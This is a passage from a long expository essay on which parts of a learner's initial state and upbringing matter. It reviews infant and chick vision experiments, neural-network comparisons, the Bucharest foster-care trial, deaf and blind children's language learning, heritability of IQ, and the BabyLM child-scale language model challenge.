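Spelke infers from such results that these expectations are more likely to come from evolution than from each baby's own experience. Her argument is roughly that babies have them before they can do much with objects, so they could not have learned them by handling things. She adds that other animals have similar expectations and that adults keep them for life.

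Empiricists reply that five months is a long time. A five-month-old who has been awake eight to ten hours a day has spent 1,200 to 1,500 hours looking at the world, and she can learn by watching as well as by handling objects. Some abilities do seem to appear after birth. In 1983 Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving behind a block that hid its middle, and the babies responded as if they saw a single rod. Alan Slater and colleagues tested newborns in 1990, and the newborns responded as if they saw two pieces. By four months, babies may have learned to see a single rod, or their visual systems may have matured.

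Researchers also disagree about what looking times measure. In 1999 Susan Rivera and colleagues found that babies about five months old looked longer at the drawbridge's full swing even when nothing was in its way, perhaps because a bigger movement is more interesting. This conflicts with Baillargeon's result without the box. A longer look shows that a baby can tell two events apart, but not that she thinks one of them is impossible. Even a better measure wouldn't show what she had learned before the test, because nobody controlled what she saw at home.

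### Chicks that have seen one object

*Controlled rearing* means raising an animal from birth or hatching in surroundings where the experimenter sets every relevant feature. Nobody can raise a baby in a room with a single object, but experimenters can raise chicks this way because chicks can walk on their first day and survive without a parent. Justin Wood, now at Indiana University, has used the method with chicks for more than a decade.

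*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 35 chicks that Wood published in 2013. He hatched the chicks in darkness and used night-vision goggles to move each one into its own white plastic chamber, 66 centimetres long, 42 wide and 69 high. Two opposite walls held computer monitors. For a week, the only object the chick saw was a virtual one about eight centimetres long, which rocked back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. In a similar experiment, Wood fed the chicks grain because it does not behave like a solid object.

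Chicks *imprint*, meaning they become attached to a conspicuous thing they see early in life and try to stay near it. The time a chick spends beside each monitor therefore shows which object it recognises. For twenty minutes of every hour in the second week, one monitor showed the chick's own object and the other showed an unfamiliar one of the same size and colour. The chick's object appeared from twelve ranges of angles, eleven of them new. From many of these angles, the unfamiliar object was the closer pixel-by-pixel match to what the chick had seen before, so a chick that only matched images would often have gone to the wrong monitor.

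The chicks recognised their object from both familiar and new angles. In later experiments, described in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, Wood and Wood (2015) found that chicks could recognise an object from new viewpoints after seeing three images of it, taken 15 degrees apart. Wood had concluded in 2013 that machinery for recognising objects from any angle is an inherent feature of the newborn brain. It seemed implausible that a chick could learn to do this from one object in a white box.

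### Networks in a copy of the chamber

Pandey and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn it from the same chamber. They built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine and moved a virtual chick around it with a camera on its head. This gave them up to 80,000 small images for each of the four versions of Wood's experiment. They trained networks on these images without labels.

The researchers then stopped the training and tested what the networks had learned. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two objects based on a network's outputs for eleven ranges of angles, and tested it on the twelfth. Random guessing would score 50%. These are some of the scores for convolutional networks, which have a built-in bias towards neighbouring pixels.

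| Network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from the order of the images | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, learning from altered copies of single images | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, learning from altered copies of single images | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The 34-layer network scored 76 percent before any training, so most of its performance came from its built-in structure. The smaller networks started lower and gained more from training. Transformers, which lack that preference, also matched or exceeded the chicks' scores when trained with a learning rule that treats images close together in time as similar. Nearly all the networks with this rule also tended to do well or badly on the same angles as the chicks.

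Pandey and colleagues, including Wood, now think Wood's 2013 conclusion needs revising. They think the newborn brain needs powerful general machinery for learning from changes over time, but not innate knowledge of what objects look like from different angles.

Their result removes one argument for innate knowledge, since the task is learnable from what the chicks saw, but it does not show that chicks learn it in the same way. The classifier also received labelled examples of both objects from eleven ranges of angles, which no chick did. With only one range, the scores fell but stayed above chance. In a further test without labels, the researchers measured how accurately each network reconstructed pictures of the two objects. The convolutional network and three of the four transformers did better with the object they had trained on.

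It is also unclear whether the networks learned as quickly as chicks. At ten images a second, 80,000 images amount to a little over two hours of looking. But the networks were trained on each image a hundred times, for a total of eight million presentations. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a newborn animal takes in about three million images in its first week.

### Failing where chicks fail

Two learners can succeed at the same task for different reasons, so it is useful to check whether they also fail under the same conditions. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects* reports that chicks recognised objects with ordinary surfaces but failed to recognise line drawings of them, in three experiments with different objects and rearing conditions. *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* describes matching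 simulations in which both transformers and convolutional networks learned from normal objects. When the training images contained line drawings, the transformers failed, as chicks do. The convolutional networks succeeded because of their built-in structure, which makes them a worse model of the chicks.

In 2025 Pandey and colleagues asked what a network has to see to start grouping objects by shape rather than colour. Wood had found that chicks could do this after being raised with a single object that had a different shape and colour on each of its two faces. Untrained transformers grouped new objects by colour, but after training on views from a virtual copy of the chicks' chamber, all but the smallest grouped them by shape. The researchers then restricted what the virtual chick could see.

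| Views from the chamber | Transformers | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| All views, in order | Learned shape | Learned shape |
| All views, shuffled | Failed | Failed |
| No head movements | Partly learned it | Learned shape |
| Jumps between places, with no views on the way | Partly learned it | Learned shape |
| Jumps towards and away from the object only | Partly learned it | Learned shape |
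| Jumps from side to side only | Mixed results | Learned shape |

The results were mixed because a three-layer transformer learned shape while the other sizes did not. When the researchers trained ten more copies of it, four learned shape, compared with nine out of ten when all views were included. The transformers therefore needed many connected views of the object, whereas the structure of the convolutional networks made up for most of the missing views. Raising chicks with the same restrictions would be informative, but a chick cannot move instantly from one place to another or keep its head still for a week.

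### Networks that control a body

In all of these comparisons, the networks learned from recorded images and had no control over what they saw, much like the kittens carried in the gondola in Held and Hein's experiment. The chicks chose where to walk and look, as the active kittens did.

Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, let the networks control the virtual chick. They trained 312 artificial chicks that could move forwards and backwards and turn. Because real chicks received no reward for approaching the object, neither did the artificial ones. Each was rewarded only for novel experience, as scored by one of three built-in measures. Each spent a million steps in the chamber and then took the same tests as the real chicks.

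| Result | Real chicks | Artificial chicks |
|---|---|---|
| Imprinted on their object | 100% | 37% |
| Average time beside their object instead of a blank monitor | 88% | 59% |
| Recognised their object from new angles | 87% | 5% |

About a fifth of the artificial chicks preferred the unfamiliar object, the mistake that matching images pixel by pixel would produce. The artificial chicks also varied much more than real chicks did. Some novelty measures produced imprinting more often than others, but the measure didn't explain all the variation. Artificial chicks with the same measure and surroundings still turned out very differently, and only their random starting connections and their own experiences set them apart.

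This result is compatible with the better results from recorded images, because the artificial chicks had a simpler visual network and had to learn to move as well as to see. They were also rewarded for novelty, which was wrong for the task because an imprinted chick wants to be near something familiar. But the result does show that a network that can learn to see from a chick's views may still be far from behaving like a chick.

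Later agents had trouble with backgrounds too. In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, researchers raised chicks with one object in front of one background. All the chicks recognised the object in front of new backgrounds, but none of the artificial chicks did, with any of the several learning algorithms tested. Wood writes in *Solving the origins of knowledge*, an essay for the International Congress of Infant Studies, that such models develop the same object recognition skills as chicks. This claim fits the networks that learned from recorded images much better than the ones that had to act.

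### How complete is the specification?

These experiments come closest so far to fully specifying both an initial state and an environment. One program contains the artificial chick's body, starting connections, learning rule and reward. Another calculates what the chick will see after any movement, including movements that no chick has made, so anyone with the code for both can rerun the chick's life from start to finish.

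The real chick's visual environment is almost as well defined from hatching onwards. Nobody can write down the chick's initial state, but Wood does not have to, because he can hatch another chick. The comparison places a learner with a known initial state and one with an unknown initial state in nearly the same surroundings, so differences in their results mostly reflect differences in their initial states.

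The match is still not exact. The virtual chick that collected the recorded images followed a programmed routine and could not see its own wings or feet. A real chick also hears, smells and feels things, and its eyes and brain developed in the egg. All these comparisons come from one research group, and the 2024 study tested its networks against a single experiment with chicks.

Chick vision may well tell us something about human vision. Pandey and colleagues point out that birds and mammals have similar circuits for processing what they sense, though arranged differently. But the chick only had to tell two objects apart in an empty room, without help. A child learns much of what she knows from people who respond to her, and she keeps learning for years past the age at which a chicken is fully grown. Gua could use a spoon and a glass, so she presumably recognised them from different angles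 much as Donald did. A complete account of object recognition would not explain why Donald learned to talk and Gua did not.

In his essay, Wood also claims that number, navigation and even language develop in networks without innate knowledge, citing a then-unpublished handbook chapter of his own. The chick experiments do not test any of these abilities in people.

### Machinery, input selection and content

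The distinction between "innate" and "learned" is too coarse for deciding what to build into a machine. The initial state can contain learning mechanisms, ways of selecting or altering input, and content (expectations about particular things in the world). Controlled rearing can help separate these three because researchers can change one while holding the others fixed.

To study **machinery**, researchers give different networks the same images. The line drawings are one example. In another, Pandey and colleagues took the learning rule that uses the order of the images and replaced it, in turn, with two rules that ignore the order. With the views of the single object, one network learned shape only partly and the other failed to learn it. A learning rule that links nearby moments seems to matter a great deal when there is little to see. Such a rule contains no information about any particular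 object, but it builds in the assumption that things usually change gradually.

**Input selection** determines which signals the machinery receives. Designers helped select the input for the transformers that learned shape by programming the training to alter the images, for instance by removing or changing their colours. Pandey and colleagues tested the alterations separately on video from head-mounted cameras worn by adults. Transformers trained without either of the two colour alterations continued to group objects by colour.

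The human eye might have the same effect. Its colour-detecting cells are much denser at the centre of the retina than elsewhere, so it is most sensitive to colour near the point where it is looking. When the researchers removed the alterations and passed the video through a filter with a small coloured centre and grey surroundings, all but the smallest transformers learned shape. The filter did not work when the coloured centre was large. The network, learning rule and video were identical, so the filter alone caused the difference.

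This may explain part of human vision, but it explains the chicks poorly, because their retinas have more colour-detecting cells than rods and they still learn shape. It does show that a general learning system may need a particular kind of eye. Samantha Wood (2026), who works with Justin Wood, now describes the group's approach as combining general networks with specialised bodies.

The best evidence for **content** comes from raising chicks in a world with the wrong physics. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) first raised eight chicks with a virtual object that never went behind anything. When the object later disappeared behind one of two screens, all eight spent more time near the correct screen during the first minute. Seven also succeeded when a screen covered the object and carried it to one side.

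The researchers then raised eight more chicks with an object that kept disappearing behind screens. For four of them, it always reappeared from behind the screen where it had disappeared. For the other four, it always reappeared from behind the opposite screen, which no continuous movement could explain. The two patterns were equally predictable, and the chicks saw thousands of examples. In the tests, when the object stayed hidden, all eight chicks went mostly to the screen where it had disappeared.

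If the chicks had started with only a general ability to learn what follows what, the second group should have learned to go to the other screen. Their failure to do so is evidence of a built-in expectation that experience does not easily change. Spelke was one of the researchers, and the result supports her view of objects better than Wood's claim that general networks are enough. But each group had only four chicks. A simpler explanation is also possible, that chicks go to the last place they saw their object, whatever they expect to find there. The trials in which the screen carried the object away count against this, although a chick might have followed the screen itself.

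Some experience still matters. Wood and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which chicks that grew up with visibly jerky objects did worse at finding hidden ones. They suggest that retinal waves, connected patterns that move continuously, could create the expectation that objects persist before the chick hatches, and that a critical period then makes this expectation hard to change. The transformers that Pandey and colleagues trained on simulated waves in 2026 make part of this plausible, but none of their tests involved hidden objects. If the suggestion is right, a model chick that starts at hatching needs the expectation built in, while one that starts earlier may need only the waves, a learning rule and a time at which that learning stops.

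## Which parts of an upbringing change how a child turns out?

Experimenters can control everything a chick sees in its first week, but they may not do this to a baby. Most of what we know about how surroundings affect children therefore comes from children whose lives differed for other reasons, such as abandonment, deafness or a new law on schooling. The studies measure different outcomes. Many use IQ, a score on tests of reasoning, memory and vocabulary, scaled so that the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. A part of an upbringing that has no effect on IQ may still affect how a child gets on with other people.

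### Children in Bucharest's institutions

One study did assign upbringings at random. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project began in 2001 with 136 children between 6 and 31 months old who had lived in institutions in Bucharest since soon after birth. The institutions fed and sheltered them, but each caregiver looked after many children, who often all ate, slept and used the toilet at the same times. The researchers drew numbers from a hat to assign half of the children to foster families that the project had recruited, trained and paid. These children were nearly 23 months old on average when they moved. The other half stayed in ordinary care. The Romanian authorities had invited the study when foster care hardly existed in the country, and they could still move any child to a family whenever they chose.

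| Average score | 42 months | 54 months | 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to ordinary care | 77 | 73 | 65 |
| Assigned to foster care | 86 | 81 | 73 |
| Never in an institution | 103 | 109 | 95 |

The scores at 18 come from *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used a different test at each age, so a change from one column to the next means little. But the foster care group stayed 8 or 9 points ahead throughout, and since children were assigned to it by random draw, the foster families very likely caused the lead.

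The true effect of growing up in an institution is probably larger than 9 points, because the researchers compared the children by their original group, wherever they later lived, and by age 18 all but 13 of those assigned to ordinary care had moved to families. The gap between both groups and the children who had never lived in an institution is harder to interpret, because random assignment did not create it. The institutionalised children weighed about 2.8 kilograms at birth, compared with 3.3 for the others, so some of the gap may date from before they were born.

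Children who moved earlier did better at first. At 42 months, those who had joined a family before 18 months of age averaged 94, and those who joined after 30 months averaged 80. Each additional month in an institution went with a loss of a little under one point, with no clear age at which it became too late to move. By 42 months, the children placed earlier had also spent more time with their families. When the researchers compared children after similar lengths of time in foster care, the early group was still ahead, 90 to 83, but with so few children this difference could be due to chance.

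*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) combines about 7,000 measurements of children in the project up to the age of 18. By adolescence, the age at which children had been placed in foster care no longer made a clear difference to their outcomes overall. Those who still lived with their original foster family tended to have better outcomes, although children with more problems may have been more likely to lose their placement.

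Foster care helped most with reactive attachment disorder, in which a child rarely seeks comfort from anyone. The benefit was 0.61 standard deviations, compared with 0.39 for IQ and 0.28 for physical size. The researchers found no clear overall effect on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder or on the one measure of the brain's electrical activity that they analysed.

Foster families differ from institutions in many ways, and randomly assigning children to one or the other cannot show which differences mattered. Humphreys and colleagues therefore examined observations recorded when the children were small. Caregiving quality statistically accounted for about half of foster care's effect on IQ at 18, and the security of the child's attachment to the caregiver accounted for 71 percent. These shares overlap. Height, weight and head size did not account for the effect. This suggests that the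 children needed a responsive caregiver more than they needed better food. But the study did not randomize the quality of care within the foster group, and Humphreys and colleagues could not rule out nutrition or better schools.

In 2017 Edmund Sonuga-Barke and colleagues reported on 165 other Romanian children, by then young adults, who had left institutions when British families adopted them. Those who had spent less than six months in an institution had about as few lasting psychological problems as children adopted within Britain, while those who had stayed longer had many more. This looks like a threshold at about six months, though the children were not randomly assigned to leave early or late. *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* concludes from the Bucharest and British studies that a child can catch up completely in height without catching up in other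 ways.

### Deaf children without an early language

The children in Bucharest lacked many things at once, whereas some deaf children have devoted parents and enough to eat but no language they can fully perceive. *The impact of early language exposure on the neural system supporting language* reports that 90 to 95 percent of deaf children have hearing parents. Most of these children are not exposed to a sign language in early childhood, and lip-reading gives them only part of what people say because many speech movements are out of sight.

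In 1990 Elissa Newport published tests of 30 deaf adults between 35 and 70, all of whom had used American Sign Language every day for at least thirty years. *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills* recounts that they all understood basic word order almost perfectly but differed in morphology, the changes in a sign's form that alter its meaning. People who had started learning the language after the age of 12 often left out required parts of signs or used fixed forms where a native signer would vary them. Even those who had started between 4 and 6, when they entered a school for the deaf, scored lower than people whose deaf parents had signed to them from birth, so thirty years of practice had not made up for a late start. A late start may also affect word order, since *Argument ordering in simple sentences*, a 2024 study of people who learned American Sign Language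 late as their first language, reports that the delay affects even simple sentences.

Starting to sign late would be a less serious problem for people who already had another language, so it matters whether late signers did. *First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers* tested how well deaf adults could judge whether sentences in British Sign Language were grammatical. Among those who had learned it between birth and about 8, earlier learners did better, even after the researchers allowed for reading age and non-verbal IQ. Among those who had learned it after 8, the age at which they learned it made no difference. Their first language was probably English. A child therefore seems to need some full language early on, spoken or signed. The comparison isn't perfect, because a deaf child who gets by in English until 8 probably hears more, or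 lip-reads better, than one who does not.

### How much do adults have to say to a baby?

In some communities, adults say very little directly to babies. If having a first language early matters this much, the amount of speech addressed to a baby might matter a great deal too.

| Community | Minutes per hour of speech addressed to the child | Minutes per hour of other speech around the child |
|---|---|---|
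| Shipibo-Konibo, Peru | 3.9 | 16.3 |
| Tseltal, Mexico | 3.6 | 21.1 |
| Yélî Dnye, Papua New Guinea | 3.1 | 35.9 |
| Tsimane', Bolivia | about 1 | not given |

The first three rows come from *Children Learn Best From Their Peers*, a 2025 study of Shipibo-Konibo children, and the last from *Infant-directed input and literacy effects on phonological processing*. For comparison, a 2019 estimate for North American homes was about 11 minutes an hour. Even so, Marisa Casillas and colleagues recorded Tseltal children and found that they began to babble, say words and combine them at about the same ages as children in Western countries.

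Researchers disagree about how to measure the speech addressed to a child. The Tsimane' figure comes from observers who noted what people were doing, while the others come from recordings, so the method may explain part of the difference. A study that counted only adults' speech would also leave out nearly half of what is addressed to Shipibo-Konibo children, because other children produced 1.8 of the 3.9 minutes an hour.

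The longest argument is about whether to count speech that the child only overhears. In 1995 Betty Hart and Todd Risley estimated that by the age of four, American children in professional families had heard about 30 million more words than children in families on welfare. Douglas Sperry and colleagues replied in 2019 that the differences between social classes change a good deal when researchers count speech from everyone in the home and the talk around the child. Roberta Golinkoff and colleagues answered that researchers should not count overheard talk, because children learn mainly from speech addressed to them.

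Evidence from the Tseltal weakens that answer. Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, found that Tseltal infants knew common nouns, and also greetings that they could have learned only by overhearing. But overheard speech may still be less useful than speech addressed to the child. *The function and evolution of child-directed communication* reviews studies in which children who heard more repetition in the speech addressed to them understood more words. Adults may also repeat themselves more to a child who is already learning the words, so the causation may run partly the other way.

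A builder could conclude that a learner needs to hear plenty of speech but doesn't need much of it to be addressed to her. Even a few minutes an hour add up. If a child is awake for 18,250 hours before her fifth birthday, she gets nearly 1,200 hours of speech meant for her at 3.9 minutes an hour, and about 300 at one minute an hour. No community has been found in which children get none and still learn to talk on time, so the lower limit is unknown.

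### Language without sight

Sight also helps children learn words, but it doesn't seem to be essential. Parents point at things and name them, and an infant can work out what "cup" means partly by seeing where her mother is looking. A blind baby has to learn words without these cues.

Children learn to talk even if they are born blind. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, a 2025 study of 36 children born blind, notes that most such children have smaller vocabularies than sighted children of the same age. *Language and communication development in preschool children with visual impairment* describes evidence that their language develops in the same pattern but more slowly. According to *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children*, children whose blindness comes from the eyes rather than the brain have no significant difficulty with syntax, including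 complex sentences. But they have trouble with pronouns, which they may not start to use productively until about 4, and they often say "you" for "I". This may be partly because they can't see whom a speaker is facing when he says "you".

Blind children also learn words for seeing. In 1985 Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl called Kelli, who at about three raised her hands when told to look up. Sighted children of her age raised their heads, even when blindfolded. Kelli had taken "look" to mean exploring with her hands. She could not have learned this meaning by watching people, so she must have drawn on touch, on how others used the word, or on both.

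Blind children can hear and most deaf children can see, so a child who can do neither is a much harder test of whether learning requires these senses. Helen Keller, Turing's example, could see and hear until she was 19 months old. Her case shows that a child can be taught through touch alone, but not that a child could learn that way from birth.

### School and a different home

Ordinary schools differ from one another much less than an institution differs from a family, and more of an ordinary part of upbringing, such as schooling, usually brings a modest gain. The effect of schooling is difficult to measure because children who do well on tests also tend to stay in school longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets with over 600,000 people, all from studies designed to avoid this problem in one of three ways.

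| Comparison | IQ points per additional year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People with similar early test scores who then got more or less education | 1.2 | The early test measures ability imperfectly |
| People whom a law kept in school for longer, and people it did not affect | 2.1 | The result applies to people who would otherwise have left early |
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 | No study had followed the gain into adulthood |

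Norway's school reform of the 1960s is an example of the second comparison. It added two years of compulsory schooling, but municipalities introduced it at different times, so boys of the same age got different amounts of school depending on where they lived. Their test scores at the military draft implied that each extra year of school raised IQ by 3.7 points.

The estimate of 1.2 points is the least secure. Suppose two eleven-year-olds both score 100, and only one later goes to university. She is more likely than the other to have had a bad day when tested, and if she did, she would have scored higher later even without going to university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability*, from 2024, reports that the effect of higher education shrinks after correction for this kind of error.

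A higher score also does not necessarily mean a general improvement in thinking. In *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) used the scores of 1,091 people at ages 11 and 70 and found that education was associated with better performance on particular skills but not with a rise in general ability. In the studies of starting dates, scores rose by 6.2 points on tests of material that schools teach and by 3.8 on other tests.

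Adoption changes more of the environment at once. In 2015 Kenneth Kendler and colleagues studied 436 sets of Swedish brothers in which one brother was raised by his biological parents and another by an adoptive family. At about 18, the adopted brothers scored 4.4 IQ points higher on average, and the gap was wider where the adoptive parents had much more education than the biological ones. The effect can be larger for children who start badly. In 1999 Michel Duyme and colleagues reported on 65 neglected French children adopted between the ages of 4 and 6, whose IQs averaged 77 before adoption. By adolescence, those in the poorest adoptive homes averaged about 85 and those in the richest about 98. Agencies do not place children at random, so some of this difference may reflect which children they placed in which homes.

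### Twins and the heritability of IQ

Twin studies measure something else, namely how much of the variation between people goes with differences in their genes. *Heritability* is that share. Identical twins have practically the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genetic differences that exist between people. If *A* is the share of variation due to genes and *C* the share due to surroundings that make twins in the same home alike, then the simplest model gives these correlations between twins:

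identical twins: *A* + *C*

fraternal twins: ½*A* + *C*

*The Genetic and Environmental Origins of Learning Abilities and Disabilities* gives average correlations for general cognitive ability of 0.86 for identical twins and 0.60 for fraternal twins. Subtracting the second correlation from the first leaves ½*A* = 0.26, so genes (*A*) account for 0.52 of the variance and the shared environment (*C*) for 0.34. The remaining 0.14 covers test error and whatever makes identical twins in one home differ, including developmental noise.

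The heritability of general intelligence rises with age. *Genetics and intelligence differences* puts it at about 20 percent in infancy, 40 percent in adolescence and 60 percent in adulthood. *Longitudinal genetic studies of cognitive characteristics* summarises a study of 11,000 pairs of twins in which it rose from 41 percent at age 9 to 66 percent at age 17. One explanation is that older children choose more of their own surroundings, so small genetic differences lead to larger differences in experience. The rise seems to apply only to general ability. *The genetics of specific cognitive abilities* finds that the average heritability of narrower abilities peaks at 60 percent between the ages of 7 and 11 and falls to 46 percent in adults.

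Researchers can also estimate heritability from DNA, by checking whether unrelated people who share slightly more genetic variants also have more similar scores. These estimates are lower than those from twin studies. *Longitudinal genetic studies of cognitive characteristics* cites 35 percent for intelligence from DNA and 47 percent from twins. In 2018 Jeanne Savage and colleagues estimated only 19 percent from nearly 270,000 people.

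Some geneticists think that the DNA estimates are too low because the usual methods miss rare variants. In 2025 Pierrick Wainschtein and colleagues supported this view with the complete genomes of about 347,000 people. On average across 34 traits and diseases, they could account for 88 percent of the heritability estimated from family relationships. The figure for intelligence may differ from this average.

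Others think the twin estimates are too high, for instance because people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones. They add that even the DNA estimates can include effects of the home, since parents who pass on a variant may also provide a home environment that is correlated with it. Comparing siblings removes most of this problem, because each sibling inherits a random selection of a parent's variants. When Laurence Howe and colleagues compared 178,000 siblings in 2022, the associations between genetic variants and years of education shrank by nearly half. The associations with cognitive ability also shrank, but by less.

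### Why shares of variance do not rank causes

Someone building a machine learner could not work out from heritability how much the environment matters, even if the figure were exact and undisputed. The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained why in 1974 by comparing genes and environment to two men building a wall. If each man lays his own bricks, we can count how many each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, as when genes and environment interact, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall is due to each.

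The problem remains even if genes and environment simply add up. Suppose a child's outcome is *G* + *E*, where *G* is the contribution of her genes and *E* that of her environment, and the two are unrelated. If each has a variance of 1 in some population, heritability is

1 / (1 + 1) = 50 percent.

Now give every child the same environment. The variance of *E* falls to 0, and heritability becomes

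1 / (1 + 0) = 100 percent.

The environment now explains none of the differences between children, but each child still depends on it as much as before. If *E* contributes 50 points to every child's score, removing it lowers every score by 50 points and leaves heritability at 100 percent.

A heritability estimate describes one population in its current range of environments. In 2003 Eric Turkheimer and colleagues studied seven-year-old American twins and found that genes explained almost none of the variation in IQ among the poorest families and most of it among well-off ones. In 2016 Elliot Tucker-Drob and Timothy Bates combined many such studies and found a weaker version of this pattern in the United States but none in western Europe or Australia, where poor families may have better access to schools and doctors.

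This also explains how IQ can be highly heritable even though the Bucharest trial found a lasting effect of foster care. Nearly all the twins in these studies grew up in families, so having a family explains almost none of the differences between them, and we can't learn from their scores what happens to a child without one. Similarly, adoption can raise every child's score while those with higher-scoring biological parents still tend to score higher than the other adopted children.

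A builder who used studies of variance to set priorities for a specification would focus on schools and parents' education, because these differ between families. The builder would find nothing in those studies about what every normal childhood includes, such as objects that fall when dropped, the same few people coming back every morning, and somebody who usually reacts when the baby cries. A machine has none of these unless its builder puts them in, so if it fails to develop as a child does, the cause may be something that no twin study could have detected.

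To find which parts of an upbringing matter, researchers would ideally remove one and see what changes. With human beings, they have to rely on misfortunes such as abandonment, deafness and blindness, which rarely remove only one thing. The table sorts the variables by what the evidence suggests so far. "Necessary above a threshold" means that a severe lack does lasting harm, while differences between ordinary homes seem to matter much less. "Graded" means that, across the ordinary range, more of the variable tends to bring more of the outcome.

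| Variable | Type | Outcome and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A few caregivers who respond to the child | Necessary above a threshold | IQ and attachment: the random draw in Bucharest; the threshold itself is uncertain |
| A full first language in the early years | Necessary above a threshold | Grammar: deaf adults who met their first language late, in American and British Sign Language |
| Food | Necessary above a threshold | Growth and thinking: *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* warns that recovery in one does not guarantee recovery in the other |
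| Amount of speech addressed to the child | Graded, with a low minimum | Word learning: correlations with repetition, but Tseltal children reach early milestones on time with 3.6 minutes an hour |
| Years of school | Graded | Test scores: 1 to 5 points a year, as Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found |
| Education of the parents who raise the child | Graded | IQ: brothers in Sweden whom different families raised |
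| Hearing, as a way to learn language | Replaceable by another channel | Grammar: deaf children whose parents sign to them from birth |
| Sight, as a way to learn language | Replaceable by another channel | Syntax: blind children, who start more slowly and have trouble with pronouns |
| Touch and being carried | Unknown | Institutions differ from families in this and in much else at the same time |
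| Gravity, lasting objects, day and night | Unknown | No study has compared children who had these with children who did not |

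## What have machines learned from a child's share of experience?

Researchers are not allowed to take conversation away from a child to see what happens, but they can remove one thing from a machine or its training data, train it again from the start, and compare it with an otherwise identical machine. The comparison can tell us about children only if the machine gets about as much experience as a child does, and most language models get far more.

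### The data gap

A language model is a network that learns to predict missing words in text, usually the next one. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (Feng and Frank, 2026) estimates that children hear roughly 10 to 100 million words during early development, while many current large models train on 1 to 10 trillion, or roughly 10,000 to 1 million times as many. BabyLM, a yearly research competition, gives the example of Chinchilla, a 2022 model that trained on 1.4 trillion words, more than 10,000 for every word a 13-year-old has heard.

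These totals exaggerate how badly the models learn, because a large model also learns law, programming and dozens of languages. To find out how much text a network needs to learn only a child's English, researchers have to train one on *child-scale data*, meaning no more data than a child receives, and usually of the same kind.

### What success and failure show

In an *ablation*, researchers remove or replace one component and train again. Feng and Frank did this on a small scale with transcripts of the talk around ten children. In one version they deleted everything the child had said, and in another, for comparison, they deleted the same amount of speech at random. Networks trained without the child's words were worse at predicting new talk from the same home by 0.26 bits per word, which means they gave the correct word about a sixth less probability on average. Removing the child's words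 hardly changed their scores on a grammar test, though the networks learned little grammar in either case.

If a network acquires an ability without some ingredient, the ability does not require that ingredient, though children may still rely on it. Failure is harder to interpret because the network may have needed the missing ingredient, a different learning rule, a body or better settings.

In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained two kinds of network on transcripts of speech to children. They then tested the networks on questions like Chomsky's example, in which "The man who is tall is sad" becomes "Is the man who is tall sad?" The networks generalised more in line with the wrong rule, which moves the first "is", than with the right one. Chomsky would have expected this of a learner without his restriction on S₀. But the networks also lacked information about what the sentences meant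 and why anyone would ask a question, so their failure does not show that the restriction has to be innate.

A success can mislead too, if the network received help that children don't get. Transcripts are already divided into words, whereas a baby hears continuous sound and has to find the words in it. The BabyView transcripts come from a speech recogniser trained on far more speech than any child hears.

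### The BabyLM challenge

Entrants in BabyLM, which has run since 2023, train a language model on at most 100 million words in one track and at most 10 million in another. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026), the organisers want to make models more efficient and also to reduce the differences between models and people, so that experiments on the models are more likely to apply to humans.

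The training data match a child's experience in quantity but only partly in kind. About 28 million of the 100 million words in the BabyLM collection come from conversations with children. The rest come mostly from children's books, film subtitles, a simplified Wikipedia and conversations between adults. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, report that the collection contained more toxic and hateful sentences than the text used to train some larger models, and they have released a cleaned version.

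Since 2025 the organisers have also limited repetition. A model in the larger track may process at most a billion words in total, usually in ten passes over its 100 million words. In 2024, models that made more passes over their data did better, but children don't hear every sentence hundreds of times.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The dogs on the sofa are asleep" and "The dogs on the sofa is asleep". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. The model does not have to produce sentences, understand them or know facts about the world.

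In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) found that some models trained on at most 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP, a test of grammar, as a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters. So large models probably don't need most of their trillions of words of training data to learn grammar, or at least not the grammar that BLiMP tests.

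Other abilities remain weak at this scale:

- **World knowledge.** A test called EWoK asks which of two continuations is plausible in a situation. Most scores stayed within a few points of chance.
- **Conversation.** Askari and colleagues tested whether models notice when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.
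- **Learning from a few examples.** Large models can often do a new task after seeing some examples of it in their input. The organisers found that BabyLM models could not do this reliably, so they still had to train the models separately on several of the test tasks.
- **Forming new words.** In one test, a model chooses a past tense for an invented verb such as "veed". Scores did not change over the first 10 to 50 million words, and only then began to rise.

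### Changing the learner and adding a teacher

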